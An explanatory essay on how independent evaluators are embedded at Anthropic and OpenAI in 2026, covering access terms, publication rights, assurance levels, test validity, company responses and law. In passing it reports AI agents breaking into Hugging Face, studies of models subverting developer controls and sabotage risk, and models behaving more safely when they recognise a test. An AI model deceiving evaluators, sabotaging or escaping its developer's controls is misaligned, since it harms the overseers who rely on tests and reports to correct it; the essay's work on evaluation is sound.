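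In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its internal models, data or staff. The two companies' terms differ greatly and affect how much a reader can learn from the evaluators' reports.

### What independence consists of

"Independent" often means only that the evaluator is a separate organisation. A reader also needs to know who pays it, who picked it, who set its questions, what it had access to and who decides what it may publish.

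An evaluator that hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to be lenient. Payment alone doesn't disqualify an evaluator, since companies pay their financial auditors too. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes disclosure of auditors' financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard terms that stop developers from shopping around for a friendly auditor. Even when no money changes hands, a developer can replace a critical evaluator with a more agreeable one. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI both choose who reviews them.

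A developer can also get a favourable report by asking a narrow question. An evaluator whose only job is to confirm a model's score on one test can do so truthfully while thinking the test is bad.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get too little time, information and access to the model, which can make their work less rigorous. Three outside researchers investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones, they had six days on site in total and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers said that the output from the agents doing the analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

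Control over publication varies too. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, asked developers about this in a survey. The possible answers ranged from evaluators publishing without the company's approval once the model is out to the company reviewing the report and publishing it itself.

An invented example shows why access and publication matter even to people who never read a report. Suppose 100 out of 200 models have a serious fault. An evaluator with full access finds the fault in four out of five of the faulty models and never reports a fault that isn't there. The evaluator therefore misses the fault in 20 models.

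| Arrangement | Chance of a fault if no bad report appears |
|---|---|
| Full access, free to publish | 20/120, or 17% |
| Full access, but the developer blocks three in four bad reports | 80/180, or 44% |
| Free to publish, but able to look in only a quarter of the places where the fault could be | 80/180, or 44% |

The reader started with a 50% estimate that there was a problem. If the evaluator has full access and can publish freely, its silence is quite reassuring. If the developer has a partial veto or allows only narrow access, either restriction means the reader learns almost nothing from silence. A developer could therefore give up its veto but restrict what the evaluator sees, and leave readers no better informed than before.

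### Replications, new tests and reviews

Evaluators can check a claim in different ways, and an announcement that a model has had "third-party testing" may refer to any of them.

The simplest check is to replicate the developer's test with the same tasks and harness. This can expose a misreported score, an arithmetic mistake or a lucky run. Outsiders can do some of this with public access, but only an evaluator with internal access can replicate a test that the developer keeps private. A replication will not reveal that the questions were bad, because it uses the same ones.

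Running a different test can reveal errors that repeating the first test would miss. Suppose a test gives the right result 80% of the time, and a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. A pass raises the reader's confidence in the claim to 80%. If an evaluator then runs a second test that is equally accurate but has unrelated faults, another pass raises it to about 94%. If the first test's errors all come from faulty questions, running the same test again leaves the reader at 80%, however many evaluators do it.

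A new test's results are harder to interpret when they differ from the old test's. The rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study, for example, don't refute OpenAI's narrower claim about its research intern. The evaluator has to show that the new test measures what the developer claimed.

Evaluators can also review a developer's reasoning without running any tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. Reviewers can find that a conclusion doesn't follow even if every fact in the report is correct. METR later concluded roughly this about Anthropic's February 2026 report.

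A reviewer usually has to take many of the facts a developer provides on trust. A developer could mislead the reviewer by leaving out the one experiment that went badly, and its argument would still look sound. To catch this, the reviewer needs to search the company's records, not just read the documents it has chosen to share.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers may not know how much an auditor relied on a company's own word when approving its claims. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices, based on deep and secure access to non-public information.

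| Level | What the auditor relies on | What an outsider can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | A particular system has the reported properties, if the company's information was honest | The best of current practice, proposed as a baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements | The findings cover risks across the company and depend less on its word | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading companies |
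| AAL-3 | Still fewer untested assumptions | The findings cover systems and processes more fully, with less room for deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | As little as possible on trust | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything that matters | Not yet feasible |

Only the highest level rules out serious deception by the developer. Until someone achieves it, every auditor's conclusion holds only if the developer hid nothing important.

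That condition is hard to remove because an auditor who can inspect every training run on a list must also establish that the list is complete. One approach would be to account for all of the company's chips, since a secret training run would leave the use of some chips unexplained. Brundage and colleagues include the allocation of computing power among the things auditors should see. They say that the technology and organisations needed for the top two levels don't exist yet, and ask developers, governments and philanthropists to fund the research.

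They also want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true. Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, so an audit that was accurate in March may be misleading by April.

Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the paper's many authors, although authorship doesn't imply that they or their employers endorse all of it. These organisations would probably get more work if developers adopted the proposal. That is a reason to have someone else check the auditors, though it doesn't make the levels less useful as a description. The paper suggests a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees US accounting firms.

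### Anthropic's evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to Reuters, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

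Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. These terms seem to have taken some bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

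METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after the current review. For now, if SecureBio published no critical review, readers could not tell whether it had found nothing to criticize or Anthropic had withheld approval.

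The third evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty's work will include testing models and their safeguards, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. It acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. This work should help it notice practical problems, but it also means Accenture gains if its clients believe the models are safe.

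METR's November report on how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research is the best evidence so far of what internal access can achieve. METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which readers could not have discovered themselves, and it was free to tell them. Because of the redactions, readers partly had to trust METR instead of Anthropic, but that is still an improvement because METR does not sell Claude.

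### OpenAI's assessors

Altman responded to Amodei's commitment by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, privileged information or architecture | No veto, narrow redactions |
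| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | A narrow investigation | Needs approval |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Models and their safeguards | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run, within agreed access | After redaction |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their developer's controls | Agreed claims, models and periods, for four months | Two reports, after redaction |
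| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | A handful of models, for six weeks | After redaction, and nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | "Deep access", without much detail | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

(Alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its developers intend. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for completing tasks.)

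Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce controls what its report says and will list the requests OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report. Transluce is therefore largely independent in its funding and wording, but much less so in its access and staffing.

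Apollo Research is sending six researchers to OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the questions they will study, such as whether training encourages models to undermine their developer's controls and whether models do so during internal use. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable. Thezvi reports that OpenAI also can't redact material merely because it is unfavourable, and that Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

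Goodfire fits the word "evaluator" least well. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. The work could improve OpenAI's models, but helping a developer debug its models is hardly checking its claims on anyone else's behalf.

None of these pilots covers the capability claims that OpenAI advertises. They won't check whether its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, whether its "research intern" can do an intern's work, or whether its perplexity chart corrects for a change of tokeniser. METR has already examined a claim of this kind at Anthropic. An evaluator at OpenAI could do the same by grading a random sample of research sessions without using OpenAI's classifier.

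### Talking to staff

Employees can tell evaluators which company records to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says employees also help evaluators find their blind spots. At OpenAI, Apollo can speak only to authorised employees whom the company selects, although it can suggest candidates. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if other employees get in touch, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. No evaluator there has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

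Apollo also can't publish what it learns from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This rule has a reasonable justification, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But it lets OpenAI keep some accurate information out of a report by declining to confirm it. Apollo can then say that OpenAI declined, so readers know that something is missing but not how serious it is.

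The rule for unapproved employees could discourage staff from speaking at all. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. thezvi reports that the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information with outside collaborators, and worries that this will make others more cautious. Whether or not the firings were justified, they will probably make employees more reluctant to contact evaluators. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would avoid much of this problem.

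### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics say OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Von Arx asks readers to imagine being an "employee" who has no Slack and can discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, calls the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to quietly walk back.

Two of OpenAI's chosen evaluators broadly agree with Korbak, who may have reasons to resent his former employer. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo considers the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment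 is narrower than METR had proposed.

In its defence, OpenAI says that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It says evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. It plans a longer assessment with Transluce, with broader access, in early 2027. It also says the pilots support its commitments under the White House Accord. This is plausible, because the accord commits it to much less than Altman promised.

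Without a standard, it is unclear exactly what counts as "employee-like" access. Even Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR, and not every employee of a large company can see everything. But an arrangement that excludes Slack, lasts weeks or months and covers only agreed topics clearly falls short. OpenAI has not kept its promise so far, though it could still do so with later assessments.

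Narrow access also limits which conclusions the evaluators can reach. One claim Apollo is assessing is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear example would refute it, and Apollo could find one in a small part of the records. To support the claim, Apollo would need to search most of the records, or a fair sample of them. EconoTimes reports that researchers at Nightingale think the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

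### Reasons for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A report that explained exactly how a model could help someone make a pathogen would prove that the risk exists, but publishing it would be dangerous. Rivals could also copy a training method for much less than the developer spent inventing it.

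Trade secrets can be relevant to safety, though. For example, how far a model's written reasoning can be trusted may depend on how the model works internally, and an evaluator who doesn't know the architecture has to take the developer's word for that part of the argument. According to Reuters, the relevance of trade secrets to safety is a key obstacle in the negotiations.

Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The public version is easier to trust if the auditor can say what kind of information is missing and whether the conclusion depends on that information. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI with the strongest publication rights have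 secured something close to this.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators may need secrecy too, to protect a held-out test set from the developer. This is harder when evaluators work on the developer's premises and devices. If the questions pass through the developer's systems, someone could keep a copy and train the next model on them. The evaluator could use each set of questions only once, but writing good new ones for every visit is expensive.

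### Independent tests can be invalid too

Access to a company's operations doesn't guarantee that outside evaluators will produce useful results. An evaluator with on-site access and every model checkpoint could still run a test that doesn't measure what it is meant to measure. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure evaluators use their access well.

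Accuracy scores on the bias test BBQ correlate more closely with reasoning ability than with other measures of bias. Suppose an evaluator with no financial ties reruns BBQ on a developer's model, gets the same score and publishes it without asking anyone's permission. Readers can be confident that the developer reported the score honestly, but it is still a poor measure of bias. The evaluator's good reputation may even make things worse, because more people will believe the result.

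The assurance levels don't remove this problem, because a company that reached AAL-4 could still have honestly passed a bad test. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to protect the validity of their tests and define their own criteria instead of accepting the company's.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what researchers measured and which claims that supports, two questions she learned to ask about biology papers. Her example is a paper that says a treatment suppresses production of a protein, on the evidence that treated cells contain less of it. The cells could instead be breaking the protein down faster, and even perfect replications of the measurement would not show which explanation is right. *Validating Claims About AI*, Stanford HAI's guide for policymakers, similarly recommends asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested,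 and what evidence connects the two.

Behavioural tests can also mislead evaluators. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave more safely than it would in ordinary use. A second evaluator who runs a similar test may then get the same falsely reassuring result. Partly for this reason, Apollo argues that evaluators need deeper access, including access to the model's internals. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says more generally in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative outside the settings where the model was tested.

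Transluce's pilot is useful because it examines OpenAI's tests as well as its models. If the pilot finds that OpenAI's alignment tests miss common kinds of deception, readers will have reason to doubt every reassuring result from those tests, including results for models that Transluce did not examine.

### Whether companies respond

A company may ignore a real problem that an evaluator has found and published. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center study by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, examines how often this happens. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about identifiable models or developers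 that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks.

For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access counted as a response if the company explicitly linked it to the finding.

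Because of the last condition, the study would count a company as not responding if it fixed a fault quietly or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. The 86% therefore measures public accountability, and the share of problems that companies ignored is probably lower. That share could still be high, and part of the complaint is that outsiders can't tell how high.

The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

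A developer could answer much of this criticism with little effort by publishing a reply to each significant finding, saying whether it has fixed the problem, plans to fix it, or disagrees. The evaluator could then test any fix. Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up, based on existing ones in industries such as food, drugs and finance.

### What the law requires

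Most of these arrangements are voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord in September 2026. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing safety practices, but it isn't legally enforceable. NPR notes that without uniform rules, evaluators have less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest with them.

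The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. It can also evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a risk on a European scale. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

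Under these powers, the developer doesn't choose the evaluator, set the questions or decide how much access is enough. However, the Commission can use them only to enforce the Act and investigate serious risks, so they don't help a customer who doubts that a model is the world's most intelligent. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, also calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define "appropriate", so a developer and an evaluator could argue over its meaning, as OpenAI is doing over "employee-like".

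California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies on disclosure. A large developer releasing a new frontier model must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. It could meet the second requirement by stating that none were. The state can also go to court and may be able to obtain internal records that way. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".
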